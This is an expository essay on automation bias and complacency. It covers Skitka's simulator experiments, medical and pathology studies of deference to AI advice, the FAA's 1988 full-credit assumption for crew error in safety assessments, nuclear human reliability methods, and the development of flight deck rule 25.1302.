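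The group's average was 0.01. When one source was more reliable, most students went with it, and when the two were equally reliable, they split about evenly. The average was −0.01 among 69 students given a scenario about a car with an oil warning, and 0.04 among 61 given one about an overheating nuclear reactor. Skitka concluded that people do not discount gauges when they have the readings in front of them, so the students in the simulator had probably failed to look. She found this encouraging because designers and trainers can influence where people look. One of her suggestions was to make automated aids less psychologically "loud", so that they do not draw attention away from everything else in the cockpit.

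People differed in ways the averages did not show. In the airliner study the scores bunched around −0.33 and +0.33, so some students leaned towards the gauges and others towards the computer. Skitka looked for personality traits that predicted which way a student leaned. She found a different weak link in each scenario: closed-mindedness in one, intolerance of ambiguity in another and a liking for order in the third.

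The car and reactor scenarios also suggested another explanation for commission errors. In these scenarios, one source indicated that action was needed and the other implied that nothing was wrong. Students tended to follow whichever source indicated action. In the reactor study, they averaged 0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges indicated one, so they leaned towards shutting down the reactor in both cases. In the flight simulator, the aid had always directed people to act, while the accurate instruments usually implied doing nothing or something else. Some of the 65% compliance may therefore reflect a preference for acting when in doubt. Skitka wanted this tested in a simulator.

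Skitka argues by elimination that people fail to look, but her argument depends heavily on the scenarios. Students who have just read that the gauges are 90% reliable and the computer 50% have almost been told the answer. Pilots don't get those numbers, and they may have to search for the readings. Mosier describes modern cockpits in which designers have hidden the data a pilot would need for a check behind a simple display. In an experiment she and her colleagues published in 2007, pilots who met conflicting information took longer, consulted more sources and double-checked more often. Under time pressure, pilots searched less thoroughly and made worse diagnoses. This fits Skitka's account fairly well, because the pilots took conflicts seriously once they noticed them but were less likely to notice them when hurried.

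More recent work shows that some people check the relevant information and still defer to the automation. Jovchevski and colleagues call this strong automation bias, and they call the failure to check weak automation bias. Their example of the weak form is an experiment by David Lyell and colleagues, in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs with a computer's help. On simple tasks, wrong advice increased omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8%. One reason was that students consulted less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

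The evidence cited for the strong form is a study by Emely Rosbach and colleagues of 28 pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 estimates, the experts dropped their own judgement for the AI's. This improved 29 estimates and replaced 38 correct ones, about 7% of all estimates, with wrong ones. The experts can't have failed to look at the samples, because they had already given their own answers. But an unsure expert may reasonably change their mind after a second opinion, and the study did not control for how confident the experts were.

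A third possibility is that a pilot looks at the contradicting gauge but does not take it in. Phantom memory would be consistent with either this or never having looked, and counting errors cannot distinguish the two. An eye-tracker would show whether the pilot looked at the gauge, but not how the pilot interpreted it.

### Why people rely on the aid

Mosier and Skitka favor the explanation that people rely on aids to save effort. Psychologists have long described people as cognitive misers, who think no more about a decision than they need to. An aid that is usually right gives them a ready answer, while checking it takes time and attention. Skitka's first experiment only partially supports this explanation. The aided students rated the task as difficult as the others did and said they had tried just as hard. Any attention they saved on the gauges did not make them better at tracking the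 target, either.

People may also defer to a machine because they think it knows better. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues found in 2002 that most participants expected an automated aid to outperform a human one before seeing either at work. In a 2024 experiment by Artur Klingbeil and colleagues, players decided whether to cooperate with a stranger after studying the stranger's record. Among those who had privately judged the stranger very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% cooperated when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. The same encouragement from a human expert had no significant effect.

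Skitka's students followed most of the automated aid's wrong directives even though they underrated its accuracy. On average they thought that it announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its directives were right, when both true figures were about 94%. A belief in the machine's superiority therefore does not easily explain their behavior. In later work, Skitka's group found only a fairly weak link between commission errors and a belief that computers make better decisions.

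The remaining explanation is that people share out responsibility. They tend to work less hard in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing. In one experiment Skitka cites, groups of three people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. An automated aid might reduce effort in the same way a colleague does. After her first study, Skitka asked the aided students whether the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and waypoints, and whether it had made them more accurate. Agreement with each idea correlated at 0.44 with omission errors, and at 0.59 and 0.66 with commission errors.

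These are strong correlations for a questionnaire, but they come from 39 students who answered when the task was over. Someone who had pressed whatever button the aid named for an hour would naturally agree that it had taken over some of the responsibility. Students who thought the aid gave wrong directives more often made fewer errors, as one would expect if suspicion leads to checking. (One sentence of Skitka's report states the opposite, but her figures run this way.)

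Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, focused on attention instead. Researchers had mostly studied complacency as a failure of monitoring and automation bias as a failure of decision-making. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap, because in both a person gives too little attention to information from sources other than the automation. That attention depends on the person's characteristics, the situation and the automation, which influence one another over time. For example, one obvious GPS failure might have led the Royal Majesty's officers to resume checking the Loran-C.

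Their model is more practical than the idea of a biased mind because it includes things that a designer controls. According to their review, automation bias tends to grow when an aid recommends a specific action instead of supporting the user's own analysis, and when it doesn't show a confidence level for each case. But competition for attention can't be the whole explanation, because Lyell and Enrico Coiera, reviewing medical studies in 2017, found automation bias in people who had only one task, such as reading a scan or an electrocardiogram. In the 1993 experiment on complacency, by contrast, people monitored badly only when other tasks kept them busy.

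### Complacency, trust and misuse

Writers often use automation bias, complacency, trust and misuse interchangeably, although they are different things. Complacency concerns how a person monitors, while automation bias concerns what a person bases a decision on. The two are hardest to tell apart in omission errors, since a person who has stopped monitoring will miss what the aid does not report. A commission error need not involve poor monitoring, as with the pathologists, who had examined their samples properly before they changed their answers.

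Trust is an attitude that does not always match behaviour. A pilot can trust an autopilot and still check the altimeter out of habit. Skitka's students followed their aid even though they had only modest trust in it.

The term "misuse" comes from *Humans and Automation* (1997), in which Parasuraman and Victor Riley divided the ways people deal with automation into four categories. Use is an operator's choice to switch the automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting it when it would help. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a job without regard for the effect on the people who remain. Automation bias is a form of misuse, as are failures of monitoring. Their examples of misuse included crews who flew into the ground without noticing that the guidance mode did not match their other descent settings.

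People can also rely too little on automation, which is called disuse. Jovchevski and colleagues point to research on algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake reject its advice even though it outperforms them. They observe that studies of automation bias almost never mention this research. When an experiment gives people only wrong advice, the only error it can reveal is over-reliance.

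Some accidents with automation do not fit any of these terms neatly. In January 1992 an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg hit a mountain. Investigators believed that the pilots meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a different mode, in which the setting "−33" commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. Specialists call this a mode error. The autopilot gave no bad advice and carried out the command the crew had unknowingly given it. The accident involved automation bias only if the crew then failed to check the descent because they assumed the automation was handling it.

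### Whether following a good aid is a mistake at all

Following an aid that is right most of the time seems sensible, so it may be unfair to call it a bias. Skitka's first experiment supports this objection up to a point. A student who always did what the aid said and never looked at a gauge would have handled 88 out of 100 events correctly. Students working without the aid averaged 83.68, while those with it averaged 88.67, barely better than if they had followed it blindly.

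But they had a third option, which was to let the aid draw their attention to an event and then check the gauge or map before pressing anything. If they had done this every time, they would have avoided the 3.92 commission errors. If they had also noticed unannounced events as often as the unaided students did, they would have caught about 2.3 more. Together these would have raised their score from 88.67 to nearly 95. As Moray and Inagaki pointed out about complacency, checking takes attention away from other tasks, and a student who looks at gauges is not looking at the target. Here the effect on tracking seems to have been small, since the unaided students watched the gauges closely enough to notice 97% of the same events and their tracking was not significantly worse.

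The students' own beliefs also make their errors harder to excuse. They thought that nearly one directive in five was wrong and knew that the gauge beside it was always right, so they had good reason to check the gauge. But little depended on the result. Saving effort may have been sensible for undergraduates earning course credit, and the experiment cannot show how the same people would behave with passengers aboard.

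Whether the aid is worth using depends on how serious the mistakes are. On Skitka's figures, it stops being worthwhile once a mistake on one of the 12 events where the aid was wrong is about 1.8 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake. Cockpit equipment is far more reliable than her aid. If an aid were wrong only once in a thousand events, and people relied on it to the same degree, a mistake on that one event would have to be about 250 times as harmful as an ordinary one to outweigh the aid's benefit. That ratio is plausible in a cockpit, where the ordinary mistake might be a late radio call and the rare one the shutdown of the only working engine. Even if a pilot is right to use the aid on every flight, failing to check it before an irreversible step can still be a mistake.

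Jovchevski and colleagues answer the objection differently. They accept that deferring to a machine can be rational, particularly when it clearly outperforms people on something they cannot verify, but they deny that a lack of confidence in oneself is enough to make deference rational. In their example, a loan officer thinks that an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy but isn't sure. An AI system rates the applicant as high risk. The officer knows that people with such incomes are under-represented in the system's data, but defers to it because it has generally been accurate. They say that if the decision turns out to be wrong, it was biased.

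The outcome alone should not determine whether the officer made a mistake, since luck can make a reasonable decision fail or a careless one succeed. The mistake was to rely on the system's general record while knowing why it might not apply to this applicant. Skitka's students were in a similar position whenever the aid and a gauge disagreed. The gauge was always accurate, so a student who noticed the disagreement had no reason to follow the aid, despite its 94% record. The pathologists had no infallible gauge. When they deferred to the AI, they were right 29 times and wrong 38 times, a difference small enough to be chance, so their results do not show whether they should have trusted it more or less.

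## Why aircraft safety assessments gave the pilot full credit

In 1988 the FAA advised aircraft makers to leave the probability of crew error out of their calculations and to assume that crews would perform any reasonable task correctly. Making this assumption is called giving the crew "full credit". An engineer who followed the advice when assessing an airliner would have left out Skitka's miss rates, 41% for students with an automated aid and 3% for those without one, even though fault trees use figures of this kind.

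The advice comes from AC 25.1309-1A, an FAA advisory circular on how to show that a large aircraft's systems meet safety rule 25.1309. Manufacturers could use other methods if these also satisfied the rule. The circular remained the FAA's formal guidance until the FAA revised it in 2024.

### How severity sets the allowed probability

In 1988 the FAA sorted failure conditions into three grades, where it now uses five, and tied each grade to a range of probabilities.

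| Grade | Effect | How often it may happen | Probability per flight hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, or a little more work for the crew | Once or more in the life of each aircraft | May exceed 10⁻⁵ |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, or much more work for the crew | Not in the life of a typical aircraft, but occasionally across all aircraft of the type | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
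| Catastrophic | The aircraft cannot continue to fly and land safely | Never in the life of all aircraft of the type | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft of one type and each flies 60,000 hours, for a total of 60 million hours. A failure with a probability of 10⁻⁵ per hour would happen about 600 times across the fleet. A failure with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour would have about a 6% chance of happening at all.

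The FAA wrote "on the order of" before each of these figures because it acknowledged that component failure rates are too imprecise to give accurate results. It expected numerical analysis mainly for catastrophic and severe major failures in systems that were complex, unusual or had little service experience.

In defining a major failure, the FAA recognised that, in the worst cases, the workload or physical distress can be so great that the crew "could not be relied on" to do its tasks accurately or completely. But over-reliance on automation usually develops when the flight is quiet and everything seems to be working.

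### How the crew enters the calculation

A failure's grade depends partly on the crew's response. If the maker can expect the crew to deal with a failure that would otherwise destroy the aircraft, it can grade the failure as major instead of catastrophic. This credit for the crew raises the allowed probability from 10⁻⁹ to as much as 10⁻⁵ per hour, so the equipment is allowed to fail up to 10,000 times as often.

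The fault tree may also include the crew, with an AND gate joining the equipment failure to the crew's failure to respond. Full credit sets the probability that the crew fails to respond to zero, which removes that branch from the tree.

In the FAA's *System Design Analysis* (1982), which the 1988 circular replaced, this method was plainly all-or-nothing. FAA test pilots were to judge whether a crew could take the necessary action in time, without exceptional skill or strength. The manufacturer could treat the failure condition as "prevented" if the test pilots were satisfied, but could not rely on the crew at all if they had doubts. Maintenance work was treated the same way, with a probability of success of exactly one.

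In 1988 the FAA set conditions for crew credit. Assessors had to consider how complicated the response was and what warning the crew would get. The warning should be "timely, rousing, obvious, clear, and unambiguous". The crew also had to have enough time and be able to act without neglecting other safety tasks. Manufacturers could not substitute crew checks for a practical and reliable warning system. The FAA also wrote that checks have no value against a catastrophic failure that comes suddenly and without warning.

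These conditions exclude many silent failures, but it is debatable whether they exclude an aid that gives wrong information while other instruments are correct. A warning could be "natural", meaning that the failure itself makes the problem apparent. Assessors could also count on crews to discover "obvious failures" during normal flying without looking for them. A manufacturer could argue that a visible disagreement between an aid and an altimeter meets either description. Mosier and Skitka later set out to measure whether pilots notice such disagreements.

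### The argument for full credit

The FAA gave its reasons in a few sentences spread over two paragraphs of the 1988 circular. Set out in order, they amount to this:

1. A safety assessment needs probabilities for the events that contribute to a failure condition.
2. Nobody can give a defensible probability for crew error. In the FAA's words, quantitative assessments of it are "not considered feasible".
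3. The rules already require a design that minimises hazardous crew errors.
4. An assessment may therefore assume that the crew will perform reasonable tasks correctly.

A safety assessment does not always need probabilities. Makers could often satisfy the FAA by comparing a system with a similar one already in service, or by describing its failures without numbers. They showed compliance with the requirement for warnings entirely in words, and the FAA could also have asked for a written account of how crews might fail. In a numerical fault tree, however, leaving out the chance of crew error has the same effect as setting it to zero.

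The claim that crew error has no defensible probability is stronger. Reports of crew errors rarely include a count of correct performances, and the chance of error changes with workload, training and cockpit layout. In 1982 the FAA called numerical estimates of human error "not appropriate" for analysing a design, which sounds like an objection in principle. The later circular used the word "feasible", which makes the objection about the available methods instead. The FAA gave no evidence for either objection, and the nuclear industry was already publishing such estimates.

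For automation bias, the weakest of the premises is that good design takes care of crew error. The FAA's examples were the placement of switches and guards that stop a pilot from moving one by accident. Such measures address the mistakes that Fitts and Jones collected in the 1940s, but they don't make a pilot check an aid that has been right for years.

Feary and Roth describe an accident of this sort in *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems*. In February 2009 a Boeing 737-800 was approaching Amsterdam with a faulty radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, on the captain's side. The crew knew about the fault but did not realise that the bad readings were reaching the autothrottle. The autothrottle reduced thrust too far, and the aircraft stalled. Its display gave the same indication for what it was doing as for what the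 crew expected it to do. Boeing knew that these altimeters failed but did not consider this a safety hazard, so it added no alerts or training for it. Boeing presumably assumed that crews would notice the loss of speed and correct it.

Even if all three premises were true, they would not justify full credit. When an analyst doesn't know a probability, the cautious choice is to assume the worst, and a compromise would be a deliberately high estimate, such as one miss in ten. Giving full credit means assuming the value most favourable to the design. Evaluation by test pilots is a real safeguard, but it mainly shows that a competent crew can do what the assessment requires. Test pilots evaluating a failure generally know that one is coming, while an airline crew on an ordinary flight does not and may fail to do something it is able to do.

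The FAA's approach still had some merit, because makers free to use their own figures for human error could have chosen optimistic ones to excuse poor equipment. Feary and Roth also point out that people often rescue systems from situations nobody planned for. A safety assessment leaves out most of these rescues, so it understates what crews contribute in one way while overstating it in another. But a pilot's ability to improvise helps only once the pilot realises something is wrong.

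### A silent failure, with and without credit

Suppose that an automated aid guides an aircraft's descent and goes wrong without warning once in 100,000 flight hours. The other instruments still show the true altitude, so the crew could catch the error, but if nobody does, the aircraft hits the ground. The rate of catastrophic outcomes is the rate of silent failures multiplied by the probability that the crew misses one:

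10⁻⁵ per hour × probability of a miss

| Assumption | Probability of a miss | Catastrophic outcomes per flight hour | Compared with the target of 10⁻⁹ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full credit | 0 | 0 | Within it |
| Students without an aid | 3% | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 300 times too high |
| Students with an aid | 41% | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 4,100 times too high |
| No credit | 100% | 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 times too high |

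Across the imaginary fleet's 60 million hours, the aid would fail silently about 600 times. Crews who missed 3% of these failures would crash 18 times, and crews who missed 41% would crash 246 times. No airliner has a record like that, so real aids must fail less often or have better warnings, or real crews must catch far more of the errors.

There are good reasons not to apply the students' figures to pilots. The students worked alone, with little at stake and little time to notice each event. Airline pilots work in pairs, train for failures and may have minutes to spot a discrepancy. But the students' aid failed often, and they knew that it could. A pilot might never see the descent aid fail in a whole career, and so could be even less likely to check it than the students were. These differences have opposite effects, and the experiment can't show which is larger.

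The example does not depend on the students, though. To meet the target, the crew could miss no more than one failure in 10,000. To demonstrate this with 95% confidence, a manufacturer would need about 30,000 trials without a miss. Each trial would need a fresh crew, because pilots who have just seen an aid fail will watch it more closely. This supports the FAA's view that nobody could produce a defensible figure.

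Showing that a design is not good enough takes far fewer trials. If 100 crews faced the failure in a simulator and five missed it, the true rate would probably be between about 2% and 11%, which is at least 160 times too high. Safety assessments should therefore take account of evidence that crew errors are common, even though it is hard to prove that they are rare.

A strict assessor would have given no credit in this example. The FAA wanted a warning wherever one was practical, and the maker would have had to add one. Suppose the warning fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed. With full credit for the crew's response, the catastrophic rate is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁹ per hour, so the design meets the target. If crews misread or dismiss one warning in 1,000, the rate rises to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or 11 times the target. An assessment that gives full credit omits the crew's share,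 which is ten-elevenths of the remaining risk.

### Software errors had the same problem

The FAA kept software out of the probability calculations, as it did crew error, for a similar reason. In paragraph 7i of the 1988 circular, the agency wrote that it was "not feasible" to assess the number or kinds of software errors that might remain after development and testing.

Instead, it referred makers to a separate standard, DO-178A, from the Radio Technical Commission for Aeronautics, an industry advisory body. This standard covers how makers develop and test software, with stricter requirements where an error could have worse consequences. Makers had to show that they had done the work the standard required, but they did not have to prove that a program would fail less than once in a billion hours.

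Crew error had no equivalent standard in 1988. The circular offered some advice on switches and warnings and left the rest to experienced judgement. Pilot licensing and training address part of the problem, but they test the pilot rather than whether a particular aid discourages checking. A rule on flight deck design, 25.1302, came later. The FAA could have treated crew error as it treated software, by requiring specific evidence about the crew in proportion to how much the design depended on it, instead of inventing a number or assuming success.

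### How nuclear power puts numbers on human error

In 1982 the FAA recommended the US nuclear regulator's *Fault Tree Handbook* to aircraft makers. It adopted the nuclear industry's fault trees but not the human error probabilities that nuclear analysts put into them. Those probabilities come from human reliability analysis, a family of methods for estimating how likely a person is to perform a task wrongly.

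The classic text on estimating human error is a 1983 handbook by Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In their method, THERP, an analyst divides a task into steps, looks up an error probability for each step and adjusts it for conditions such as stress. The analyst also allows for dependence between errors, because someone who has made one mistake may be more likely to make the next.

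The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, published in 2022, describes a current American method. The analyst first writes an account of the situation and identifies the tasks that must succeed. Each task can fail in up to five ways: people may fail to detect something, understand it, decide correctly, carry out the action or coordinate with another team. The base probability of each kind of failure depends on how familiar the situation is, how good the information is and how complex the task is. The analyst then multiplies this probability by weights for other conditions, such as poor training or distraction. A separate calculation gives the probability that the task takes longer than the time available.

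The lowest failure probability the NRC allows is one in 10,000 for detecting something or carrying out an action, and one in 1,000 for understanding or deciding. A crew would have to do all four to catch the failed descent aid. Even with ample time and the lowest value for each, the combined failure probability is about 0.0022, or one in 450. That gives a catastrophic rate of 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is 22 times the aviation target.

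Less favourable conditions raise the figures quickly. If no alarm or instruction prompts people to look for a piece of information, the base probability that they fail to detect it is 5%. If key information is misleading, the base probability that they misunderstand the situation is 30%. These are estimates for nuclear plants and are no more valid for pilots than the students' results are, but they make it hard to believe that the true figure for a silent failure is near zero.

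They also suggest a practical reason for keeping such numbers out of aviation. The NRC uses its estimates as part of a larger calculation of a plant's risk, where an error probability of one in 1,000 may be acceptable. The FAA applied a limit of one in a billion to each catastrophic failure condition. If it had accepted realistic figures for crew error, manufacturers would have had to design aircraft that almost never relied on the crew to prevent a catastrophe, or the FAA would have had to relax its limit.

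### What these methods cover, and how well they work

The NRC's tables include some problems with automation. Operators are twice as likely to misunderstand a situation if they either cannot predict how a system will behave or cannot see how it might fail. They are nine times as likely to make an error in carrying out an action if the division of work between people and automation is unclear.

None of the entries in the tables covers relying too much on an aid. The closest deal with missing safeguards. For example, if procedures give no guidance to seek confirmation when data may mislead, an error in understanding becomes 30 times as likely, which would raise the lowest value from 0.1% to 3%. A lack of cross-checking makes a detection failure ten times as likely. An analyst who knows that a crew has stopped cross-checking can include this in the estimate, but cannot use the tables to predict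 that a crew will stop because its equipment has worked so well, as may have happened on the Royal Majesty. The NRC also provides guidance on dependence between one human failure and the next, but automation bias makes a human failure depend on an equipment failure.

The accuracy of the estimates is hard to judge. The NRC preferred data from working plants and considered laboratory experiments with students the least practical source. For many conditions it had no usable figures, so it entered weights of 1.1 or 1.2 as placeholders. In 2019 six analysts tried out the software, but they skipped the stages in which an analyst works out what the task involves, and the NRC stated that the exercise did not validate the method. Those stages matter because studies comparing several methods had found that differences in how analysts understood a task were an important reason their results differed.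 According to the NRC (2025), a working group of analysts who evaluated the method recommended improving both the method and its guidance.

The results can also depend on the analyst's technical choices. In one of the NRC's examples, an action takes about 20 minutes and about 30 minutes are available. For the same operators and plant, the probability of running out of time is 0.29% if the analyst models the available time with one common statistical distribution and 2.5% with another.

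Human error is even harder to estimate in highly automated plants. Radziszewski and Sakurahara (2026), in *Quantifying and Reducing HRA Uncertainty in Advanced Reactors*, call the NRC's method state of the art but note that its data come mainly from conventional reactors. Using a simplified version of the method, they found that the high end of the plausible range for an error probability was 1.9 to 3.6 times the low end, and could be five to ten times with fewer than three data points. These ratios are only a rough guide because they come from invented data resembling the NRC's, and they do not cover disagreement between analysts or conditions missing from the model. Feary and Roth say that traditional methods work best for routine, well-practised tasks, while the greatest danger comes from unusual situations, including those where sensors give misleading readings.

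So the FAA had reason to distrust precise figures for crew error, but a safety assessment often doesn't need precision. An estimate wrong by a factor of ten can still distinguish a crew that misses one failure in 20 from one that misses one in 10,000. Human reliability analysis can do this for tasks similar to those in its data. It does not yet model over-reliance on a dependable aid or have the data to estimate it.

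### Sandia's attempt to bring the method to aviation

Sandia National Laboratories, which had helped develop human reliability analysis since the late 1950s, tried to adapt it to flying at the end of the 1990s. *Aviation Safety Human Reliability Analysis Method (ASHRAM)* (Miller, 2000) describes the result of a two-year project that Sandia funded. The project started from ATHEANA, a nuclear method based on the idea that serious errors happen when plant conditions and human weaknesses combine to make the wrong action seem right.

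Miller's main example was the 1989 crash near Kegworth, England, in which the pilots of an airliner with one damaged engine shut down the other one. Crews routinely train to shut down a damaged engine, and an assessment that gave them full credit would assume that they do it correctly. ASHRAM instead has analysts look for conditions that could lead a competent crew to choose the wrong engine. In Miller's judgement, one such condition was the display of engine vibration, which pilots had learned not to trust and might ignore even when it was accurate. This distrust is the reverse of automation bias. Another condition was the pilots' expectation that vibration would fall if they reduced power to the damaged engine, so any drop in vibration could seem to confirm a wrong choice.

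ASHRAM was mainly a way of finding possible accidents, and estimating their probability was optional. For that step, Miller referred analysts back to ATHEANA. Under ATHEANA, analysts treat an error as virtually certain in some situations and its probability as negligible in others, and they estimate the rest with older methods or expert opinion. Giving the pilot full credit ignores the situations in which an error is virtually certain, which are the ones a designer most needs to find.

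Miller also explained why the nuclear approach did not transfer easily. Nuclear analysts could usually start from an existing risk assessment of the whole plant, but aviation seldom had one. The nuclear industry had also set up a databank of human error probabilities, although few had contributed to it, and Miller knew of no such databank for aviation. More recent proposals for quantifying flight crews' errors include *Flight safety assessment based on an integrated human reliability quantification approach* (2020) and *Flight safety assessment based on a modified human error risk quantification approach* (2024).

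## How the problem passed to human factors specialists

A profession can take over a safety problem by naming it, studying it, or taking responsibility for showing that a design controls it. Investigators and pilots, not safety engineers, named over-reliance on automation "complacency" in the 1970s, and psychologists working with NASA named it "automation bias" in the 1990s. Human factors researchers were already studying the problem by 1980. Responsibility for showing that designs control it came much later, when Europe adopted an explicit, general rule on designing flight decks for crew error in 2007 and the United States followed in 2013.

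### A request to combine two kinds of analysis

NASA's Ames Research Center began human factors research on pilots in the 1950s and started an aviation safety programme in 1973. Over the next decade its emphasis moved from how pilots control an aircraft to how they take in information and make decisions. NASA published Wiener and Curry's questions about cockpit automation in 1980. It wanted to expand this work, so it asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science and engineering, to assess its plans.

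The National Research Council's *Aircrew-Vehicle System Interaction* (1982) came from a committee of 12 that included people from both professions. Its members included the president of System Safety, Inc., the chief human factors engineer at Douglas Aircraft, and the manager in charge of integrating the flight decks of Boeing's 757 and 767. The committee thought that highly automated flight was inevitable. It also warned that nobody had the data or a tested method to predict how automation would affect crews, and that adding more automation anyway might create new risks.

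NASA had proposed four lines of research: how to divide work between crew and automation, how to design displays and controls, how to measure workload and performance, and how to assess the reliability of crew and machine together. The committee wanted NASA to concentrate on measurement and reliability and leave detailed design guidelines to industry. Above all, it wanted a method for predicting how people would fail, which engineers could combine with their existing hazard analysis of the hardware. Researchers would have to express human performance in a form "compatible with the equations" for the aircraft's reliability. The committee expected designers to use the method, and the FAA to use it in certification.

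In the same year, the FAA was discouraging aircraft makers from using the kind of figure that the committee wanted NASA to develop. The committee acknowledged that the data did not exist yet, and suggested that NASA learn from the nuclear industry, which was starting to include human errors in its safety analyses. In 2000, Miller still knew of no databank of human errors in aviation.

### Money for human factors research

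In the early 1980s the FAA relied on NASA and the Department of Defense for much of its human factors research. The US Congress gave it a larger role through the *Aviation Safety Research Act of 1988*, which directed it to study how human factors relate to accidents, find ways of correcting human errors that affect safety, and develop "a human-factor analysis of the hazards associated with new technologies". Congress thereby made hazards, the safety engineer's subject, part of a human factors research programme, though it did not tell anyone else to stop analysing them.

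Congress authorised $25 million solely for human factors research in fiscal 1990, about a tenth of the $246.5 million authorised for FAA research that year. The FAA's total research budget grew from $153 million in fiscal 1988 to $218 million in fiscal 1992. Much of the increase went to aircraft safety, security and human factors, according to *Aviation Research* (1992), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. In 1990 the FAA issued a National Plan for Aviation Human Factors, developed with other agencies, industry and human factors experts.

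NASA had its own programme on aviation safety and automation. In October 1989 it held a one-day workshop in Virginia for about 30 people, whom it described as discipline experts, automation and human factors researchers, and research managers. Skitka later reported her experiments on automation bias to NASA.

The airlines wanted this research too. Charles Billings wrote in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991) that their trade association had put automation first in its plan for improving safety through human factors. The association worried mainly that nobody had "a scientifically based philosophy of automation" for deciding which tasks to give to the machine and which to the pilot. Billings, who had worked on NASA's first report on pilots' confidential accounts of incidents, set out to supply one.

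By 1991 highly automated airliners with two pilots had been in service for ten years, and accident rates had not risen. Billings nevertheless saw accidents associated with automation as a new class of preventable mishap. One of his examples was the altitude alerts and take-off configuration warnings that designers had added as backups to catch steps that pilots missed. After years of dependable service, these devices had become the crews' primary alerts. In accidents at Detroit and Dallas, the crews apparently did not check that the aircraft was set up correctly for take-off, and the warning that should have caught the omission did not work.

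As on the Royal Majesty, the crew's check and the warning may not have been independent defences. Billings responded with design principles rather than a way to calculate this dependence. He wanted automation to be predictable, keep pilots informed, make errors less likely and tolerate those that still happened.

### The FAA's 1996 report

On April 26, 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 people, after the crew and the autopilot had made opposing control inputs. The FAA set up a team to study how crews and automation interact in modern airliners, and published its findings as *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996). The team consisted mainly of test pilots, human factors specialists and university researchers. It also included two aerospace engineers from the FAA's certification service, but nobody was listed as a system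 safety specialist.

Pilots told the team they often asked about their automation, "What is it doing now?" For every aircraft type in the study, the team heard concerns that pilots could lose track of which mode the automation was in. It found that traditional safety assessments often failed to reveal such weaknesses before an accident. People in the industry repeatedly told the team that a design feature must be safe because it had not yet caused a crash.

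The team also criticised certification. The design rules dealt with human performance mainly by limiting the crew's workload, and gave regulators no adequate way to judge whether a design would lead crews into error. In the Strasbourg crash, for example, the crew had probably confused a rate of descent with an angle. Somebody had pointed out during certification that the two displays were similar, but the people involved concluded that other indications would clear up any confusion and that crews would monitor the descent. The Strasbourg crew did not check the descent in time, and the FAA team wrote that the certifiers' belief "appears to have been incorrect".

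The team listed complacency, having too little to do and being absorbed in one task among several "hazardous states of awareness", using "hazardous" in the loose sense. It recommended teaching crews about these states in the near term and, in the longer term, researching how to tell whether a design encourages them. It also urged manufacturers to make human factors a core discipline of flight deck design, because they often brought in specialists late and gave them limited roles.

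One paragraph of the report describes something close to a handover of the problem to human factors specialists. An advisory working group was revising rule 25.1309, which requires the safety assessment, and considering a proposal to make applicants account for crew and maintenance errors. The FAA team thought human error was a much broader subject than 25.1309. It recommended that the group keep the rule's existing wording on crew error and "defer further regulatory changes" to a new working group. The new group would include engineers, human factors specialists, test pilots, researchers and industry representatives.

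The team with the human factors specialists asked the 25.1309 group, which was responsible for the safety assessment and was considering doing more about crew error, to leave the subject alone. The team understandably wanted regulators to change all the rules on human error together, and feared that separate groups would produce a patchwork. The report includes the request but not the 25.1309 group's answer. The FAA later set up a separate human factors working group, and it did not replace its 1988 guidance on the safety assessment until 2024. This is consistent with the 25.1309 group having agreed, but slow rulemaking could have had the same result.

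A British minister told Parliament in 1997 that the UK's Civil Aviation Authority was considering the report's 51 recommendations (Hansard, 1997).

### What rule 25.1302 requires

The FAA asked the Human Factors Harmonization Working Group to review the rules on flight deck design, and the group reported in June 2004. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted the resulting rule, 25.1302, in 2007. The FAA adopted it in *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), 17 years after the report on automation.

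Earlier rules covered matters such as the position of controls and the visibility of instruments. But according to the guidance on 25.1302 in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, aircraft makers had "little or no guidance" on dealing with crews' limitations and errors. Regulators had also accepted some features they knew contributed to errors, on the grounds that training or procedures would reduce the risk.

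The rule applies to equipment that pilots use from their seats. An applicant must show that trained crews can do their tasks safely with it, which involves four requirements:

- The equipment gives the crew the controls and information they need.
- Controls and information are clear and accessible, and show the crew the effects of their own actions where safety depends on it.
- The equipment behaves predictably and lets the crew intervene.
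- As far as practicable, the equipment helps the crew manage the errors that one can reasonably expect, assuming that they act in good faith.

In the earlier example of a descent aid that goes wrong without alerting the crew, the manufacturer must assess how often the aid fails and with what result. Under 25.1302, it must also consider whether pilots can tell what the aid is doing, notice that it disagrees with the altimeters, and recover. In its guidance, the FAA asks the manufacturer to describe what the crew should conclude and do when one display conflicts with another. The FAA added that the safety assessment covers such conflicts too, so both rules apply in the situation where commission errors occur.

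The rule's text does not mention over-reliance, but the FAA discussed the opposite mistake, in which a crew ignores a genuine alert because they believe it is a false alarm. The FAA counts this as an error that the design must help the crew manage. The same reasoning should apply to a crew that follows a faulty aid because they believe it is right, since both crews are acting in good faith on a mistaken belief about their equipment.

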